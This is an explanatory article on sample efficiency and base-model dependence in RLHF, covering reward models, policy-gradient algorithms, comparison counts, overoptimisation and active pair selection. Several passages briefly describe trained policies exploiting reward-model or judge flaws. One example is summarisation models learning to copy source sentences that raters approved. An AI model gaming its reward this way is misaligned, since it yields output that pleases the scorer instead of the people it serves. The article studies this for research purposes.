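# Sample efficiency and dependence on strong base models in reinforcement learning for language model alignment

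## How language models are trained with reinforcement learning from feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes how a language model behaves after its initial training on text. The model generates responses, people judge which are better, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. Companies use RLHF to make models follow instructions and produce less toxic or invented output, which makes it one of the main practical tools of AI alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to do what people want. But RLHF requires a great many judgements and generated responses, and it works well only when the model already produces good responses fairly often.

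Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. An engineer usually fixes the rule for that reward in advance, for example by using the score in a video game. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF as reinforcement learning without such a predefined rule, in which a human in the loop sets the objective and refines it during training. They trace the idea to two independent 2011 papers on learning from preferences between behaviours.

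### From text prediction to comparisons

A language model is first pretrained on a huge body of text. Its developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. The resulting base model has absorbed grammar, facts and a fair amount of common sense, but capturing the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user asks. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "objective mismatch". Developers can't simply train the model on the user's goal instead, because for many requests, such as the paper's example of asking for something funny, nobody knows how to write that goal as a formula.

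Most developers next apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. The recipe that became standard around the launch of ChatGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for this step, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning usually starts from the fine-tuned model, although some runs start directly from a base model.

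Next, the starting model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to a large pretrained language model, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four responses at a time, so that each reading of a prompt was used to compare more responses. They asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores. Choices are also noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

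### Fitting a reward model

The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, people are predicted to prefer each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Fitting the reward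 model means adjusting it to minimise −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), averaged over all comparisons, where y₊ is the response the person preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

The reward model can score as many new responses as training needs without a person present, which is the main way the method reduces human effort. Christiano and colleagues estimated that it reduced human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude in their experiments on games and simulated robots.

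### Updating the policy

The model in training goes by the name of the policy, written π, because it is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The starting model is π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is an average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over those responses, and it grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's. In effect each response earns an adjusted reward, R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. If training makes a response ten times as probable as it was, its reward falls by 2.3β. If training lifts a response from one chance in a million to one in two, the deduction is about 13β.

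Ziegler and colleagues use this KL penalty to preserve some variety in the output, keep the text coherent, and keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model can score reliably.

To improve the policy, one needs to know how the expected reward changes with the parameters. Written out in full, that gradient is a sum over every response the policy could possibly generate, which nobody can compute. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the sum into an average over responses drawn from the policy itself, and a batch of samples is enough to estimate an average:

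∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x)]

For each sampled response y, the policy gradient multiplies ∇log π(y | x), the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable, by the advantage, which sets the size and sign of the step. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline b, typically an average reward. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Responses with rewards above the baseline become more probable, and the rest become less probable. A response that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, even if it would have earned a high reward.

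Three algorithms come up constantly in this literature.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF, takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. It clips the objective so that it stops improving once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the batch was sampled. PPO also trains a value model, usually about as large as the policy, which predicts the eventual reward from each token onwards and serves as the baseline.

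*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt. To calculate each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are about 1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure.

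Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model or a sampling loop. It does this by replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Basic DPO is off-policy, meaning that it trains on responses from an earlier or different model. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, or close to it, because they keep sampling new responses from the model as it changes.

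### Rewards from programs and from other models

The policy gradient also works with rewards that don't come from people. A verifiable reward, for example, comes from a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. By August 2026, training on such rewards had become the dominant way to improve reasoning after pretraining, according to *PaperGym* (2026). Verifiable rewards require no preference comparisons, but they cover only tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and coding.

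Developers increasingly use AI feedback for open-ended tasks. Another language model, the judge, may choose between two responses as a person would, or grade one response against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria whose marks add up to a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable domains but make it depend strongly on the judge's quality. *PaperGym* adds that the judge must run several times for each response, and that the model being trained can learn to exploit flaws the judge misses.

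The reward source also affects the objective. Lambert observes that many developers who train on verifiable rewards turn off the KL penalty. This makes some sense because a program that checks answers does not become unreliable on unusual text the way a reward model does.

In 2026 the training recipe has many more stages than the original sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 that many others copied, went through large-scale training on verifiable rewards, then a final mixed stage that added reward models for general preferences. Developers of more recent systems often train several specialist models, each with its own SFT and extensive reinforcement learning. They then merge the specialists by training one final model to imitate them on responses that the final model itself generates. By Lambert's count, Kimi K3 was merged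 from nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten each. Laboratories do not agree on the order of stages, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not released full details of theirs.

### Four things that "sample" can mean

Sample efficiency is the improvement a method gains per sample. A sample can be a comparison, a prompt, a sampled response or a generated token, so the term means little unless the unit is specified. The counts of these units can differ greatly within a single training job.

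Suppose a company collects 10,000 comparisons and fits a reward model to them. It then runs GRPO for one pass over 5,000 prompts, sampling 16 responses to each, for a total of 80,000 responses. At an average of 500 tokens per response, the policy generates 40 million tokens. The number of samples used is therefore 10,000, 5,000, 80,000 or 40 million, depending on whether one counts comparisons, prompts, responses or tokens.

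A method that reaches the same quality with half the comparisons saves human labour, but the model still generates 40 million tokens. Cutting the group from 16 responses to 8 halves the responses and the tokens, but people still have to make the same number of comparisons. A second pass over the same prompts doubles the computation. With a verifiable reward, no comparisons are needed, although someone still has to supply 5,000 problems with known answers.

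Actual training runs also use far more sampled responses than human judgements or questions. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on their writing-style tasks with 5,000 human judgements, but they trained the policy on 2 million sampled responses of 24 tokens each, or 400 per judgement. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses per question, each limited to 1,024 tokens. One pass through those questions produces 9.2 million responses and up to 9.4 billion tokens.

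Pass@k, a common measure of what a model can do on problems with checkable answers, is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%.

### Random weights and pretrained models

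Reinforcement learning was known for needing a lot of data long before anyone applied it to chatbots. DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games, used 200 million frames, or about 925 hours of play, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). The human players it was compared with had two hours to get used to each game. A later agent, Agent57, needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reduced that to 390 million.

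Agents of this kind begin with random weights, so at first they press buttons more or less at random, and learning stalls if this rarely earns points. Christiano and colleagues found that in the driving game Enduro, random play seldom overtakes another car, so a standard algorithm had little to learn from. Agents trained on human feedback did better there than those trained on the game's own score, because the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

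Random exploration would fail with text because there are too many possible outputs. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 24-token continuation could take more than 10^112 forms, nearly all of them gibberish. Pretraining removes most of this problem by concentrating probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that it also removes much of the need for PPO's added complexity, which was designed for the large, noisy updates of training from scratch. In their RLHF runs, clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and REINFORCE, essentially the plain policy gradient given above, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on every combination of model and dataset they tried. They used fairly small models and two datasets, so the ranking of algorithms may not hold everywhere. The low clipping rate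 matters more here because it suggests that a policy with a pretrained start changes only slightly from one update to the next.

### The two costs

Reinforcement learning from feedback needs a lot of data, first enough human judgements to make the reward model reliable and then a far larger number of sampled responses to update the policy. It also depends on a strong starting model, because the policy gradient can only reinforce responses that the policy already generates. Researchers call the probability that the starting model gives to good responses its coverage.

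Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, isolated this dependence on the base model with a deliberately trivial task. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation and gave no credit for near misses. Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced the quotation in 3.52% of responses before training and 99.9% after. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to only 10%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.00%. Differences in size or pretraining data might explain some of the gap, but Clay and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the quotation beforehand. That raised its starting rate to 14%, and the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 98.7%.

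The need for many samples and the dependence on a strong base model compound each other. With groups of 16 responses, as in the hypothetical job, a success rate of 3.52% per response means that 44% of groups contain at least one success. At a rate of 0.48%, only 7% do, and the remaining 93% contain only failures, with no difference between responses to learn from. Training a weaker starting model therefore takes more sampled responses for each useful update.

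It is less clear how much of this applies to human preferences. A reward model scores every response, so a group of 16 mediocre answers still has a best and a worst. Graded scores helped in Clay and colleagues' task, where Qwen3-1.7B rose to nearly 50% when it received partial credit for strings close to the quotation. But preference training has a weakness that a programmed check lacks. The responses that people compare also usually come from the model, so if it never produces a certain kind of good answer, the reward model has to estimate that answer's value without any comparisons that include it.

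## How many human judgements a reward model needs

The number of comparisons used to train a reward model has grown from a few hundred to more than a million since 2017, mainly because developers moved from single tasks to assistants that must handle almost any request. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game. For each comparison, contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to choose between them, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

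In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, collecting more than 5,000 human choices among four options made little difference. Raters preferred a model trained on 20,000 choices to one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for positive sentiment and 53% for vivid description. Summarisation was harder, and after 60,000 choices the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The hired raters approved, perhaps because they treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers picked the same option as the hired raters only 46% of the time.

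Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) put much of their effort into closing the gap between raters' judgements and their own. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout. Collecting the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labour. Raters now agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

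Evaluation also uses human judgements. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyses the full public release of Stiennon and colleagues' data, which has more comparisons than the original headline figure. It counts 92,842 training comparisons and another 84,625 in the validation splits, which served mainly to evaluate models.

General-purpose assistants needed broader data. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Because these pairs overlap, 36 comparisons from one ranking provide less information than 36 separate judgements would. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected roughly 160,000 comparisons for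 an early version of Claude. Meta collected more than a million for Llama 2 in 2023.

Little public information exists for 2025 and 2026. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are Nvidia's HelpSteer sets, and HelpSteer3-Preference contains a little over 40,000 comparisons. Lambert describes a small commercial contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches for six weeks, with much of the early data thrown out. Many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human data. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI judgements their latest models use.

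### What one comparison can teach

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Disagreement between raters lowers this a good deal. Suppose a rater picks the response that most people would prefer with probability q, and beforehand either response is equally likely to be the better one. The rater's choice then carries

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

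bits about which response most people prefer. At q = 0.73 this is about 0.16 bit. Ten thousand such comparisons carry at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, roughly two lines of plain text.

Asking several people about the same pair makes each label more reliable but requires more judgements per pair. A majority of five such raters is right 87% of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the five judgements yield about 0.45 bits of information, while five judgements on different pairs could yield up to 0.79 bits.

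The result depends on which agreement rate goes into the formula. The researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed with one another 73% of the time, but that rate compares two people who can both be wrong. If they made errors independently and at the same rate, each would match the majority about 84% of the time, and a comparison would carry 0.36 bits.

Some of this noise is carelessness. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimated that its annotators made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Training the raters can't remove all the noise, because many pairs are close in quality. People judge pairs that are further apart more reliably, but a passable reward model could often have predicted their answers, so the choice of pairs matters.

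Reward models trained on real human comparisons improve slowly as data is added. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8 points. A reward model built on a stronger pretrained model could therefore need fewer human comparisons.

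### A bound on the error

The standard theoretical result comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a prompt and response, r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y), and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who fits weights θ̂ to n comparisons by the usual method, maximum likelihood, then has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

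‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

where C is a constant. The most important symbol is n. The λ term can shrink along with the rest, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed. Greater confidence, meaning a smaller δ, is cheap because it enters only through a logarithm.

The constant γ equals 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L caps the length of the feature vector and B caps the length of the weight vector, so no reward exceeds LB in size. When rewards can be large, people's choices become nearly certain and give little information about how large the differences are. Raising LB from 1 to 3 multiplies the required n by about 19. The small positive number λ keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons leave some features untested.

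The unusual norm on the left-hand side weights each direction of error by how much the compared responses differed in that direction (formally, by the matrix Σ + λI, where Σ averages the outer products of the feature differences). This hides the bound's main weakness, which is that it barely limits error in directions where the responses rarely differed. If raters never see a pair in which one response admits uncertainty and the other doesn't, the estimated weight on admitting uncertainty could be badly wrong even after a million comparisons, and the bound would still hold.

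This matters once a developer trains a policy on the estimate. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall multiplies the error above by a second factor, which grows when the best policy's responses have features that the comparisons rarely varied. They also construct a problem with only four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. If the policy is pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts a margin for uncertainty before choosing, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The KL penalty has a similar effect in practice.

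The bound is useful for showing how the error scales and where comparisons can't help, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many labels to buy. It assumes the features are fixed, while training a real reward model adjusts all its layers, and nobody knows the right d for "helpfulness".

### Sampling more responses adds no human information

Once trained, a reward model computes scores from parameters that the human comparisons have already determined, so scoring another million responses adds no information about what people want. Extra samples do help the policy find responses that score highly, and for a while those responses are also better. When a program checks answers instead, each check establishes a new fact about whether a response is correct. Gains from heavy sampling in mathematics therefore may not carry over to a learned reward model.

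Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turn this into a ceiling. In their model every possible response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a policy allowed a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, the gain in true reward can't exceed

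σ √[ 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ]

The second term follows from the number of relevant responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so even perfect knowledge of the relevant responses allows a gain of only about σ√(2 log(2pM)). More sampling and stronger optimisation can raise K but don't change the second term. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from about 3.3σ to 3.9σ, a gain of 20% for ten times the labour.

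The proof's independence assumption rules out generalising from one response to similar ones, which real reward models do, so the experiments matter more. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Gains in the large model's score followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for noiseless labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

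### Overoptimisation

Optimising a policy too hard against an imperfect reward model makes the policy worse. Stiennon and colleagues found this when they had people judge summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation undid the gains, and eventually people tended to prefer summaries with lower reward model scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the source of truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, using PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores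 highest.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of the later decline. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxies had smaller β. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

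More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly than larger proxies did. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. This shows that the reward models were limited by the number of judgements rather than by computation. The threshold of 2,000 may not be general, since Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results contradicted part of the pattern.

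Collecting fresh labels during training should help, because the policy drifts towards responses that the original comparisons didn't include. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final score if α and β stay constant and the distances add up, though they didn't test this. In Ziegler and colleagues' earlier summarisation experiments, raters preferred the policy trained with continuously collected labels 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons of the original model's output. Continuous collection made no difference on the simpler style tasks. According to Lambert, Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 stages. However, old labels lose some of their value each time the model changes.

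Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold model is a simplification. Real raters can be wrong about what they want or choose answers that only look good, and a setup that treats one model's score as the truth can't capture that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, so overoptimization evidently occurs even without a reward model.

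### Early plateaus

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, studied the effect of more computation when the reward model stays fixed. They trained more than 20 models, mostly from the 9-billion-parameter GLM4-9B, and sampled 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. Most of the improvement came from going from 1 response to 4. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5 using 4 responses per prompt, and to 53.6 using 16. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 52.3 using 4 responses and 53.0 using 16. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences, performance dropped markedly at 16 responses.

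More prompts didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues gathered over 200,000 and found that benchmark scores rose quickly and then levelled off while the reward kept climbing. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in a smaller comparison. A 200-billion-parameter policy starts from a higher score, and a much smaller reward model may be unable to improve it much further, so these results don't establish a general rule about large models.

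Adding data for the reward model helped more than adding data for the policy. In a test on 11,000 mathematics questions, adding new questions improved the reward model more than adding solutions to the same questions. The gains from new questions were still close to linear at the end of the test.

These results fit the idea that a fixed number of judgements limits what the policy can gain, but they don't prove it. About 60% of the reward model's training data was mathematics and code with labels for correctness, and most of the benchmarks test reasoning, so the study provides only a little evidence about human preferences. Prompt quality may be another limit. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% and 50% lowered overall performance, and attributed the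 drop to a scarcity of good prompts.

### Buying cheaper labels from a model

If human judgements are the bottleneck, a language model can supply them instead. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, gave a model written principles and had it choose the less harmful of two responses. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues extended the idea to other tasks in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2023).

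AI labels can be plentiful, but their value depends on the model that produces them. When Lee and colleagues had models of three sizes label pairs of summaries, the smallest agreed with human preferences about 63% of the time, the middle one 74% and the largest 78%. The remaining disagreements are also harder to remove than ordinary rater noise. Independent mistakes by many people tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but if a single AI judge consistently favours long answers, a reward model trained on a million of its labels will learn the same preference. Human raters share biases too, including a liking for flattery, so the difference is one of degree.

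AI feedback thus reduces the need for human labels by relying more on a strong model. This suits a developer who trains a small model and can use a much better one as judge. A laboratory training the world's best model has no better judge, so it must rely on judging being easier than answering. That is often true, but it becomes less certain as answers get harder to check.

### The case that labels turned out cheap

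A few tens of thousands of comparisons is fewer than people once feared a reward model would need. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

Much of the earlier work on alignment tried to infer human goals from indirect evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a reward from people's behaviour. This approach was appealing largely because it might need less human input. Some alignment researchers conclude that this advantage matters little if direct comparisons are affordable, and that the field should focus on the ways RLHF fails even with plenty of labels, such as when raters approve answers whose errors they can't see.

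The argument is persuasive for the kinds of judgement people have mostly been asked to make, but weaker for work that takes a long time to assess. Five thousand comparisons at five seconds each take about seven hours. If each comparison required an hour's study of two long pieces of code or research, 5,000 would take one person two and a half years of full-time work, and that person would have to be an expert.

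## Choosing which responses people compare

A developer with a fixed number of comparisons can choose when to collect them and which responses to show the raters. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compare three schedules. In offline RLHF, the starting model generates all the responses, raters compare them, and the developer then fits one reward model and trains the policy against it. In periodic RLHF, the developer collects comparisons of the latest policy's responses in large batches (25,600 comparisons in the paper). After each batch, the developer retrains the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters on all the comparisons collected so far. Meta's 14 rounds of collection for Llama 2 were periodic in this sense. In online RLHF, the developer updates both models after every small batch (64 comparisons in the paper), and the updated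 policy generates the next responses.

Many papers also use "online" in a weaker sense, for any on-policy method, including PPO with a fixed reward model, even though nobody provides new judgements during training.

### Fresh responses and old judgements

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that even the weaker kind of online training has an advantage over offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, labelled the pairs in four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies trained directly on those pairs. For the online policies, a separate preference model trained on the same labels judged pairs of fresh responses as the policy changed. Both used the same loss function, a relative of DPO called IPO,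 and most policies had 770 million parameters.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often against a fixed opponent. Their best scores were higher on all four tasks, by a wide margin for summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. Both methods started from the same judgements, so the advantage must come from how each method uses them.

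Online training seems to do better than offline training because each pair comes from something close to the current policy. Tang and colleagues tested whether the advantage came instead from the wider range of responses that an online policy learns from. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order, and trained an offline policy on the result. It did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it came close to the online score. Light shuffling did no harm.

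Pairs of higher-quality responses, written by a finished online policy, also barely improved an offline policy that started far below that level. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Comparing responses that the policy would almost never write helps little, since users won't notice if a probability falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion. Such changes can still reduce the loss, because it depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. In these experiments, offline training often lowered the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones even more.

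The advantage of online training may be smaller for other losses and larger models. With a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred response, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data caught up considerably on two of three tasks, though ordinary offline data caught up more slowly.

The preference model also became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from those in the original dataset, so people eventually need to judge the new responses too.

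### Choosing the most informative pair

Sampling fresh responses is still passive because raters compare whatever the policy produces. Active exploration instead chooses the pairs of responses whose comparison should improve the model most.

To choose useful comparisons, the developer has to distinguish a reward model's ignorance from disagreement among people. Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer response A to response B. Its data may have included many similar pairs on which people split evenly, so that another comparison would add little, or it may have included nothing similar. A single reward model outputs 50% in both cases, but the developer can tell them apart with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If every member predicts about 50%, people probably do split evenly. If half predict 10% and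 half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the data don't determine which response people prefer. The variance of the predictions is close to 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

Asghari and colleagues built their algorithm on this idea. The policy and the reward model both start from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Training 100 separate reward models of that size would take a great deal of computation, so they attach 100 small networks, called heads, to a single shared model. The heads add less than 5% to its parameters. Each head is the sum of a network with fixed random weights and a trainable one. The fixed network makes each head's initial predictions arbitrary and different, and training corrects them only where there are comparisons to learn from, so the heads continue to disagree elsewhere. Another head, without the fixed random network, supplies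 the reward for updating the policy.

Each cycle has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing every token from the five most probable.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, the 100 heads predict which response a rater would choose. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. A rater chooses between the two responses in that pair.
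4. The 64 choices update the shared model and its ordinary head, and then the 100 ensemble heads one by one.
5. The policy takes a step using the new reward model, and the cycle starts again.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about the water in lettuce and melons is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them provides no useful information. The pair with the most variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

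In step 5, a response y that the algorithm has paired with y′ contributes

[P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε] · ∇log π(y | x)

to the policy's update, along with a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's own parameters. If the reward model predicts a 70% preference for y, then without ε the two responses get weights of +0.2 and −0.2. The small positive constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", raises both. If ε were 0.05, the weights would be +0.25 and −0.15.

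Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Reducing the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both produced a worse policy. Adding a constant such as the nudge to every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged only if the responses are a fair sample from the policy. Here the responses contain only high-probability tokens, and the algorithm often trains on the best and worst of 16. The nudge therefore tends to raise the probability of text that was already likely, which may stop the policy from drifting into nonsense. This explanation is a guess, since Asghari and colleagues arrived at their design largely by trial and error.

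The experiment used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Online RLHF with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, so some of this tenfold gain comes from updating online rather than from using active exploration to choose pairs.

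The algorithm also cuts the number of comparisons far more than the number of sampled responses. For each comparison, it samples 16 responses to the labeled prompt and 16 to a prompt that nobody labels, and it uses the second 16 only to update the policy. The total is about 640,000 responses for 20,000 comparisons. The offline version samples four responses per comparison, two for the rater and two for training the policy, or about 800,000 responses for 200,000 comparisons.

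### How solid the gains are

In this experiment, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the comparisons in place of people. The same model then graded the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Using the same simulator to label preferences and grade the policy can hide overoptimisation, because a policy that learns the simulator's biases sooner scores higher. The simulator also chooses between responses using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model assumes. Human raters, by contrast, get tired, differ in their values and misread things. An algorithm that selects the pairs for which its reward model's predictions are least certain could run into these problems more often than one that picks pairs at random.

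In the experiment's favour, every method used the same simulator, which is much larger than the policy, so its preferences are not trivial to learn. But offline RLHF is a weak baseline. Periodic RLHF, which is closer to what Meta did in 2023, also clearly beat offline RLHF, so the gain over periodic RLHF must be smaller than the gain over offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues also say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

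Their projection of a 1,000-fold gain at one million comparisons is much less certain. It comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate w after n comparisons, with separate values of a and b for each algorithm. Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline comparisons needed to match n efficient ones grows as a power of n. To go from a tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons to a 1,000-fold gain at one million, that power has to be about 2.2. The projection therefore relies on the offline curve continuing up to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

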